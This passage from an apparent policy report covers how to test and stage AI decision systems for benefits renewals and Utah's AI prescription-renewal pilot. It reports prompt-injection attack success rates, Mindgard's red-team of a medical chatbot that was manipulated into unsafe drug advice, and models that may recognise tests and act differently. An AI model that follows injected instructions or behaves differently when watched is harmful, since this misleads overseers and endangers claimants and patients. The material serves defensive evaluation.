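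Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defences and 2% of the time against one of the trained models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. An agency that buys only an automated test may miss attacks that people would find.

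The table shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security. It doesn't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences. Nor does it show what a typical claimant could manage, because their attackers had plenty of computing power.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap. They compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each defence on one small model, and the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. They also trained their own defence, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is encouraging, but they tested the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases per model, and nobody outside the team had yet had a chance to attack the defence.

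### Measurements from late 2026

Newer models resist fixed attacks well, but adaptive attacks still work. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that operate a web browser on 1,024 tasks, allowing up to 64 attempts per task. Results for four of them, as shares of tasks, were:

| Model | Original attack | After adaptation | Adapted, to change an answer | Adapted, to change stored data or settings |
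|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

A buyer who looked only at the original attacks would have chosen GPT-5.5 over Sonnet 5, although adaptive attackers succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5. The last two columns matter even more to a benefits office. All four models resisted attempts to change something in an application better than attempts to change an answer. The answer matters most to the agency because a false "income verified" is enough to release a payment.

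Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used stronger attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 synthetic scenarios in which a model used software tools for a user and the attacker had to make it take a specific, unrelated action. Up to 16 attacking agents worked together on each scenario, sharing notes and a total budget of 320 queries. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%. Three leading open models resisted in 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

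Those figures came from tests in which Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it instead, it resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries. A tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. Security evidence can go out of date even when the agency changes nothing, because attackers get access to better models.

In some ways the experiment was a harder test for the models than the agency's attackers would be. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model. Their attackers also received a score after every attempt, including partial credit for near misses, whereas a claimant gets a letter days later. With a weaker attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all scenarios when its reasoning was hidden from the attacker and in 92% when it was visible, which is a good reason to leave the model's reasoning out of refusal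 letters.

Anthropic recently reported a more favourable result, with no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 129 random trials would still allow a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. That limit would apply only to attacks like the ones Anthropic tried, because nobody can randomly sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

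Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from another benchmark, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk depends on how an organisation uses a model as well as which model it chooses. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the earlier Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The agency therefore needs a test of its own configuration.

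### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A *p* of 0.5% is realistic for a resistant model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, repetition has this effect:

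| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 15 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

A supplier could truthfully report an attack success rate of either 0.5% or 39% for the same system, so anyone reporting such a rate should state whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and how many attempts each scenario allowed.

Attack attempts are often not independent. In a benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks succeed 10% of the time in 1 scenario out of 20 and never in the rest, the average success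 rate is 0.5% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 5% of scenarios, rather than the 39% expected if every scenario had that average rate and attempts were independent.

Attackers who learn from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5's attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt would imply 27% after 64 independent attempts, but attackers who revised their attacks reached 65%. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and the agency should measure success at the number of attempts it expects to face.

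When an attack already succeeds often, a partial defence makes little difference to an attacker who keeps trying. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested open models and found that the outcomes of repeated attempts were close to independent. A warning in the model's instructions reduced the best attack's success rate from 50.9% to 45.4% per attempt. Over ten attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once was 99.8% without the warning and 99.5% with it.

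The agency can limit attempts. If it allows three submissions per renewal, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success each time gets through about 1.5% of the time. After a third failed submission, the case should go to a caseworker instead of being refused, because honest claimants also resubmit forms when they forget a payslip.

A limit on each claimant's attempts does little when many people try. If all 1,000 claimants who aren't entitled try three times, about 15 of them will succeed that week, and they can tell the others how. Advisers and fraud rings can spread attempts over many names, so the agency should also count submissions by adviser, device and bank account. It can't count practice attempts made on a rented model. Practising on one model may well help against another, because some attack strategies in the public competition worked across several model families.

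### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

In January 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's public medical chatbot. *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to spread false claims about vaccines and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. The chatbot also wrote a clinical note with triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an addictive painkiller. Doctronic sends such notes to a physician before a consultation. Mindgard says that it reported the problems on 23 January, that Doctronic's support system closed the report twice, and that Mindgard published its findings on 3 March.

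Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (MedCity News), co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the Utah system was "structurally different". It looks up medications in the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It covers a list of 190 drugs. In *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (Axios), Pavelle also said that controlled substances such as OxyContin are excluded whatever a conversation or note contains.

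Utah largely agreed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users" and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. At that stage, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could not prove or disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

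Doctronic has the better argument on the OxyContin claim. If the controls work as Pavelle describes, a patient can't get an OxyContin prescription by manipulating what the chatbot writes. Mindgard didn't request any prescriptions, so it didn't show that a patient could.

The test is still evidence about any parts the two systems share. The Utah system asks patients clinical questions, and a list of permitted drugs can't show whether the answers are true or whether the model assessed them properly. The test also exposed a weakness in human review, since a physician who relies on a manipulated note may approve what the attacker wanted. The agency has the same problem if its caseworkers read only the software's summary.

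Utah's assurance about typical users doesn't cover attackers. Pavelle told Axios that adversarial testing was continuing but gave no results. The 99.2% accuracy figure has a similar weakness to Mindgard's test because it came from urgent care cases, not renewals. Utah could resolve the dispute by having independent testers attack the renewal system itself, using fictitious patients and with the connection to the pharmacy blocked.

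### Limits outside the model

No test can rule out a successful attack, so the agency should plan for one. A usable criterion is that the damage stays within an amount the agency has accepted in advance, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The limits that contain the damage have to be outside the model, in ordinary program code that applies them the same way however persuasive a document is. The NCSC also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that restrict what the system can do.

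*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. The researchers gave a model three secret strings and tested nine configurations, eight of them with defences, using an automated attacker that learned from each round. Most of the defences looked strong after 25 rounds of ten attacks each. In longer runs, every defence used alone except one leaked most or all of the secrets, some after about 40 rounds and the strongest after 277. The exception was a program that checked each reply for text from the model's instructions and blocked any match. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, either alone or combined with the other defences. When the researchers removed it from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, though never a secret.

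However, the task was very narrow. The program searched for exact matches to known strings, and the researchers counted leaks the same way, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the check and not been counted as a leak. The agency has no such list of forbidden strings, because "income: 900" may be true for one claimant and false for another. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

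Code can still enforce limits that don't depend on the claimant's documents. It could restrict the system to actions in its scope, such as renewing at the current rate without changing bank details. It could also compare the income the model reads from a payslip with payroll figures obtained directly from the employer. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC advises giving a model no more privileges than the people interacting with it. A claimant can't approve her own benefit, so the model that reads her documents shouldn't be able to change the payment record.

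The agency can then calculate the most it could lose to manipulation in a week. If all 1,000 claimants who aren't entitled fooled the model, at an average cost of 400 per error, the agency would lose 400,000, far more than the 240,000 the system saves. Suppose the agency catches 900 of them by checking employers' payroll figures. The loss falls to 40,000. If 500 claims a week, including those of the other 100 attackers, have no payroll figures to check against, the agency could send all 500 to caseworkers for 10,000. Leaving aside caseworkers' own mistakes, this review is worthwhile if it prevents more than 25 successful attacks a week. Attack tests can help the agency judge whether to expect that many.

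Refusals need a limit as well, because someone with a grudge could write a letter to get another person refused. The code could block any automatic refusal based only on a third party's letter.

Testers can check these limits without knowing how to attack a language model. They replace the model with a dummy program that always gives the answer an attacker would want, and submit claims that should hit each limit. If the dummy can raise a payment or change a bank account, the system fails. A test of the model's resistance becomes easier to pass when the attackers are weak, but the result of this test doesn't depend on their skill.

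The agency should also commission independent testers who know the system's design to run an adaptive test of the complete system. The testers should try to obtain money using both forged documents and hidden instructions, making at least as many attempts as the threat model allows. The system passes only if no attack gets past the limits and the worst-case loss stays below the accepted amount. Because attackers improve, the agency should repeat the test at least every six months, even if the system hasn't changed.

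Some systems won't be able to pass these tests. If a payment is large, can't be recovered and depends entirely on documents the applicant supplies, there may be nothing outside the model to check it against. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The agency should leave those payments to caseworkers, who can phone the employer before any money goes out.

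## Handing over authority in stages

The agency's system has passed its accuracy audit and security test, but it has never decided a real claim. The agency can now give it authority in four stages. In the first, the system only records what it would have decided. In the second, a caseworker approves each decision before it takes effect. In the third, a caseworker reviews each decision after the letter has gone out, and in the fourth, caseworkers review only a sample. Each stage provides evidence that the previous one couldn't, but from the third stage on, a wrong decision can reach a claimant before a caseworker has checked it.

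### Why test results may not carry over to live use

Live cases may differ from the test cases. Doctronic's 99.2% match with physicians' treatment plans came from urgent care. In the same cases, the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time, according to the company's proposal to Utah, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Critics point out that the 99% finding was not peer reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). A larger problem is that urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a prescription may have taken the drug for years, and the AI has to judge whether anything has changed. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the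 AI's recommendations to renew. This rate measures something different from the 99.2% match, so the AI didn't necessarily get worse, but nobody could have predicted the 91% from the urgent care results.

People also change their behaviour once software makes the decisions. The agency's test files contain documents that claimants prepared for a caseworker. If claimants believe that nobody will read their letters, some will stop explaining an odd payslip, and the system will have less information than it had in the test. The people who choose an automated service may also differ from those who don't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites this unknown self-selection as one reason nobody can yet be confident that AI renewals are safe.

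Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran ordinary code that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Researchers have found statements in advanced language models' reasoning that a task looked like a test, and invented names or round sums can reveal one. To check for this, the agency could add 200 of its sealed cases to the live queue and block the letters and payments at a later point that the model can't observe. If the system made 2 errors on these cases in the audit but makes 12 in the queue, the agency shouldn't rely on the audit.

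### Shadow running

In shadow running, caseworkers decide all 10,000 renewals as before, while the software decides the same cases and its answers go only into a log. Claimants face no new risk as long as caseworkers can't see the log. The agency pays 200,000 a week for the caseworkers' reviews and another 20,000 for the software, at 2 per case.

During the trial, the agency sees how the system works with real data feeds. For example, the payroll feed might arrive late on Mondays, and the software might treat the missing income as zero and approve the claim. A test on complete files would not expose this fault. The trial should last long enough to include a month end and preferably the yearly change in benefit rates.

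The log also shows where the software and the caseworkers disagree. If caseworkers err in 3% of cases, the software errs in 1.5%, and the two never err on the same case, they will disagree on 450 renewals a week. The caseworkers are wrong in 300 of those, so the agency can't count every disagreement as a mistake by the software. An adjudicator has to determine the right answer in all the disagreements, or a random sample of them, and in a sample of the cases where both gave the same answer.

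Shadow running can't show how claimants would respond to the software's decisions, because they never receive them. For example, it can't show whether claimants would understand a refusal letter or how many would appeal.

### From approving every case to checking a sample

When caseworkers start approving the system's drafts, the agency learns how well caseworkers and the system work together. If caseworkers overrule only 1% of drafts, the system may be very good, or they may have stopped reading. The agency can find out which by planting 50 wrong drafts a week, counting how many caseworkers catch, and blocking the rest from going out. Suppose the system itself produces another 200 wrong drafts a week. If caseworkers catch 80% of the planted errors, about 40 wrong decisions will probably reach claimants, but if they catch only 20%, about 160 will.

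Delegation begins when the agency moves its review to after the decision. For the first time, it can see appeals, complaints and changes in what claimants submit. Claimants bear the risk until someone reviews their file. The agency keeps paying for 28 days after a refusal, so a caseworker who reads the file within two working days can withdraw a wrong refusal before the claimant loses any money. A pharmacy may hand over a drug within hours, so reviewing decisions afterwards is a much bigger step for a prescription service than for this agency.

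Reviewing every decision afterwards takes as much work as reviewing it beforehand, so managers will be tempted to skip this stage. They can make it less work by delegating 1,000 renewals a week at first and leaving the other 9,000 at the approval stage.

In the last stage, caseworkers review perhaps 500 random cases a week, which costs 10,000 instead of the 200,000 it would cost to review every case. Nobody reads the other 95% unless the claimant appeals. A fault that affects 10 claimants a week has a 40% chance of appearing in that week's sample, and claimants bear most of the harm until someone finds it.

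### Promotion and demotion

The agency should write down what will move the system up or back before the first stage begins. Using the audit's limits, it might adopt these rules:

| Stage | Moves up if | Moves back if |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | At most 12 errors in 1,000 random cases and 7 wrong refusals in 300; data feeds work for four weeks | Not applicable, but the count restarts after any change to the model |
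| Approval of every case | Caseworkers catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors | The supplier changes the model, or a data feed fails |
| Review of every case afterwards | Live decisions meet the same error limits; no unexplained rise in appeals | Either error limit is exceeded, or an attack succeeds |
| Review of a sample | Already at the last stage | A weekly sample of 500 contains 12 or more errors |

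The planted errors matter for promotion because the next stage depends on caseworkers noticing mistakes after the letters have gone out.

The weekly limit of 12 errors is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. A system with a true error rate of 1% would reach it in about one week in 200, and one at 4% in 98 weeks out of 100. A system exactly at the 2% ceiling would reach it in about three weeks out of ten, so it would probably lose its current level of authority within a month.

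Promotion should require a signature, but demotion should be automatic. Each extra week of full review costs 190,000 more than sampling, so someone will always argue for promotion and against demotion. Reaching a certain date or number of cases shouldn't be enough for promotion, because a bad system reaches them too. Approvals and refusals can be at different stages. For example, the agency might check only a sample of approvals while a caseworker still signs every refusal.

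### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

Utah's pilot begins at the approval stage, and its agreement with Doctronic includes no shadow running. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software compares the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing histories, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change one. If the records show a different dose, if the information conflicts or if the case is complex, the software must pass the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came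 from an AI.

The formulary, the list of drugs the system may renew, has 192 entries, ranging from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. According to the state's May memorandum, it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum also proposes that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before a refill, and it asks for a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

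This contradiction weakens the memorandum's main argument. Critics wanted the AI to consult each patient's full medical record, because a dispensing history lacks laboratory results, blood pressure readings and recent diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, partly because the formulary had already excluded the drugs for which the records mattered most. Its better argument is that many prescriptions are already renewed with no more information than the AI has. Most states let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. An estimated 22% of Utah adults also have no primary care provider, so requiring the full record could exclude people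 who have no other easy way to renew.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and denied, the number that physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. A patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a hospital without telling Doctronic may therefore never appear in the reports. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

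### How many patients, and which review

Press accounts conflict on the stages. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and then a random 10%. Becker's Hospital Review also describes 250 per class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the 10% sample begins in phase two.

The signed agreement has a different arrangement:

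| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

So the 250 are patients, counted across the whole formulary. Requiring 250 renewals in each of the formulary's nine drug classes would make 2,250. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), also describes phase two as review of each prescription soon after it is issued. Sampling begins in phase three.

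The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. Read literally, it would let phase two begin with the 251st patient, however often physicians had disagreed with the AI about the first 250. The state's letter also requires the system to show "consistent safety" before it moves up, but doesn't define the term. If physicians agreed with the AI on 91% of renewals, the state could call that a pass or a fail, and Doctronic couldn't know in advance which.

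Utah has not rushed its pilot of Doctronic's AI, which Fierce Healthcare found still in phase one after seven months. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The AI was therefore still advising, and Utah had not yet delegated the decision in the sense used here.

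### The first five months

Utah published figures for the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information for the rest. They found 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

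| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement was about 85%. The 87 unnecessary escalations made patients wait a little longer and gave physicians some extra work. The 65 disputed renewals matter more for safety. In phase two, all 65 would have gone to a pharmacy before a physician looked at them. In phase three, with a 10% sample, a physician would probably see six or seven of them.

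According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then looked at the disputed renewals, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but can never lower it. If the first physician agrees with a share *a* of the recommendations, and the second sides with the AI in a share *d* of the disputes, the reported rate is

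*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

which can't be less than *a*. Here it is 91% + 9% × 2/3 = 97%. If both physicians decided by tossing a coin, the reported rate would be 75%.

Nobody reports a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician accepted. If second physicians had objected to one in 15 of those, about 6% of recommendations would have moved from agreement to disagreement, cancelling the gain. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often a single physician accepts the AI's recommendation. The second review still helps determine whether an objection was reasonable, but to get a fair rate, Doctronic would need to include a random sample of accepted renewals in it.

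The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, claims that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The five-month figures can't confirm this, because they include second opinions only on disputed cases.

Even the 91% figure has weaknesses, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, the physician might unknowingly approve a renewal for a patient who had fainted twice that week. To test for this, an independent physician could interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

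The state has started an independent evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare and the slides, which also list outside validation of Doctronic's data. Neither source gives results. About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that the disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied those risk ratings, using a published scale. The department also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

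### What 250 patients can show

The published accounts of the five-month figures give percentages but not the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the sample included 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180 of them, and the 95% interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

Suppose phase one ends with 250 patients and no serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, which would mean 120 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Phase two could provide much stronger evidence, because if the next 1,000 patients also had no serious errors, the limit for that phase would be 0.3%.

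The upper limit on the rate of serious errors is far higher for any one class of drug. Five of the 192 entries cover blood thinners and related drugs, so if the 250 patients were spread evenly over the formulary, only six or seven would be taking one. If seven patients had no serious errors, the upper limit would be about 35% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few cases). This is a good argument for the version reported in the press, with 250 renewals per class, although the parties didn't sign that version.

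The 1.2% figure also depends on the 250 patients being a random sample of future ones, and early users may be unusually healthy or good with computers. Counting renewals instead of patients would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because one person's renewals share the same medical history. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

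Phase one measures whether physicians see a mistake in the file. It can't measure harm from the AI's mistakes if physicians catch them before the pharmacy gets the prescription. The harm from some renewals might become apparent only weeks later, which is one reason to wait between phases.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after it was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter dated 20 April that called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that each refill needs clinical judgement about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

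The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a physician approved every renewal in phase one, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to review the data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The state's reply is convincing about phase one. A patient is probably at no more risk when a physician has read the renewal than when their own doctor clears a long queue of refill requests. But the board objects mainly to what comes later, when no physician makes the judgement before the patient gets the drug. The American College of Physicians also objected in June to any AI that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. Safety in phase one doesn't answer that objection, because the physician's review may be what kept patients safe.

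Someone still has to compare the pilot with the service patients get now. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that renewals add unpaid work to doctors' already crushing administrative load and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thinks the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than dismissal. Running out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment also harms patients. The pilot could measure whether it reduces that harm by comparing how often patients run out of medicine with and without AI-driven renewals.

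The risk to patients also depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but according to the May memorandum, its terms of service denied malpractice liability and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's later slides list updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

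### Widening scope and licences for AI

In a separate commentary reported by TechTarget, Mello warns about "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted a system, the supplier may be able to make significant changes without the initial scrutiny.

Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some escalations overly cautious. Based on the five-month figures, approving all of those cases would raise the share of requests the AI renews from 72% to about 81%. The additional renewals would all be cases the AI previously escalated as doubtful, and the earlier 91% agreement rate doesn't cover them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy should therefore treat a new threshold as a new system and restart the count. Pavelle also hopes to add injectable drugs once the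 system has proved safe.

So far the scope has narrowed. The state's slides list one drug removed from the formulary, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. But Utah has also widened its programme by approving other companies' pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced in October 2026. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI choose a new prescription from a short list of acne creams and gels.

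HealthDay reports that a physician will review Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, then review those for the next 400 retrospectively each week. After that, monthly checks will cover at least 10%. If no serious errors occur in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for a cream that mostly causes redness or peeling, but it wouldn't be for a blood thinner. Utah seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The other two companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients isn't enough.

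Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for licensing clinical AI, according to TechTarget. Utah's slides outline a similar model, in which an AI would complete federally evaluated training, then a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and then remain subject to enforcement by the state's licensing division. A licence would give regulators a familiar way to restrict or suspend a system, and it would make the decision to give the system more authority independent of the company's enthusiasm for it.

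The comparison with doctors has limits. A licence for an AI would have to name a version and a scope, as the agency's approval does. A regulator that suspended a popular system would also have to find physicians for all its patients at once.

### An AI arbitrator with a human final award

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes in the United States, keeps its AI at the approval stage. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The association trained the software on past construction awards. The software drafts a decision with reasons, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final award.

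This caution makes sense because a losing party has few grounds for challenging an arbitration award in court, so a mistake is hard to undo. Evidence also accumulates slowly. The benefits agency receives 250 renewals in a morning, but the association, at five disputes a week, would need almost a year to collect that many cases. Even if the system made no serious errors in those cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

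Even when a human arbitrator signs the award, the association still needs to test whether the draft sways the arbitrator. It could have a second arbitrator decide some of the same disputes without seeing the draft, then compare the two awards.

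## Escalation to people and fallback when the system fails

Once the system decides most renewals, the agency's caseworkers still handle the cases it escalates, and they take over all renewals when the agency switches the system off. A plan for either job can look sound but fail on a day when the agency needs the same caseworkers for both.

### What triggers an escalation

The simplest trigger for escalation is a fixed rule. For example, a rule can send a renewal to a caseworker whenever a document is missing, the claimant asks for a person, or the payslip differs from the employer's payroll figure by more than 5%. Staff can read and test such a rule, and it works the same way however confident the model is. But it catches only situations that someone anticipated.

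A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built a way to pass the case to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists 12 false assumptions about oversight, one of which is that the system will hand over such cases by itself.

One such mechanism estimates the chance that each answer is wrong and escalates the case if the estimate is above a threshold. Another runs two models and escalates whenever they disagree. Suppose each model gets 200 of the 10,000 renewals wrong. If they never err on the same case, they disagree on 400, and escalating those leaves no errors among the rest. If they share 100 of their errors, they disagree on only 200 cases, and the system issues 100 wrong decisions without escalating them.

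The agency should apply the fixed rules first and never let the model's confidence override them. If a payslip is forged, the model may read it correctly and still assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

### The cost rule for a single case

The agency can also apply its break-even error rate of 8% to a single renewal. If the system has a 14% chance of deciding it wrongly, an automatic decision costs 0.14 × 400 = 56 on average. A caseworker's decision costs 20 for the review plus an average of 0.03 × 400 = 12 for her mistakes, or 32 in total, so the case should go to her. If the system's chance of error is 5%, an automatic decision costs 0.05 × 400 = 20 on average, which is less than 32, so the system should decide the case.

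The threshold for escalation depends on which mistake the system could make. If a wrong refusal costs 1,000 and a wrong approval costs 200, as before, the system should escalate a proposed refusal above 5% and a proposed approval above 13%. For simplicity, the following example uses a single threshold of 8%.

Suppose the week's renewals divide like this:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Renewals | Expected errors |
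|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 30 |
| 1.5% | 2,000 | 30 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 60 |
| 14% | 500 | 70 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 |

The agency can automate the safest group alone, or add the others one at a time. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and plotting the error rate against it gives a curve that usually rises as harder cases come in. Here are five points on that curve, with the weekly cost of reviews and errors:

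| Coverage | System's errors | Error rate among cases it decides | Caseworkers' errors on the rest | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 120 | 140,000 |
| 80% | 60 | 0.75% | 60 | 88,000 |
| 92% | 120 | 1.3% | 24 | 73,600 |
| 97% | 190 | 1.96% | 9 | 85,600 |
| 100% | 280 | 2.8% | 0 | 112,000 |

Total cost is lowest at 92% coverage, where the system escalates both groups above the 8% threshold. At 97% coverage, its average error rate would still be just under 2%, even though 500 of the cases it kept would each have a 14% chance of a wrong answer. Meeting the overall error ceiling therefore doesn't show that the agency has set the threshold correctly. The table also shows that a supplier can advertise almost any error rate by choosing the coverage, so a buyer should ask for error rates across the full range of coverage.

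These figures assume that caseworkers err in 3% of escalated cases, as they do in ordinary ones, but cases that are hard for the system are hard for people too. If caseworkers got 10% of the escalated cases wrong, the threshold would rise to 15%, and the 500 cases at 14% would be better left with the system. The agency needs to measure its caseworkers' error rate on escalated cases before it sets the threshold.

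### Whether the confidence figure is right

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If it decides 1,000 renewals with 95% confidence, about 950 of the decisions should be correct. The cost rule fails without calibration. If the system reports a 5% chance of error for the 500 renewals where the true figure is 14%, it decides them all itself and makes 70 mistakes, while caseworkers would have made 15.

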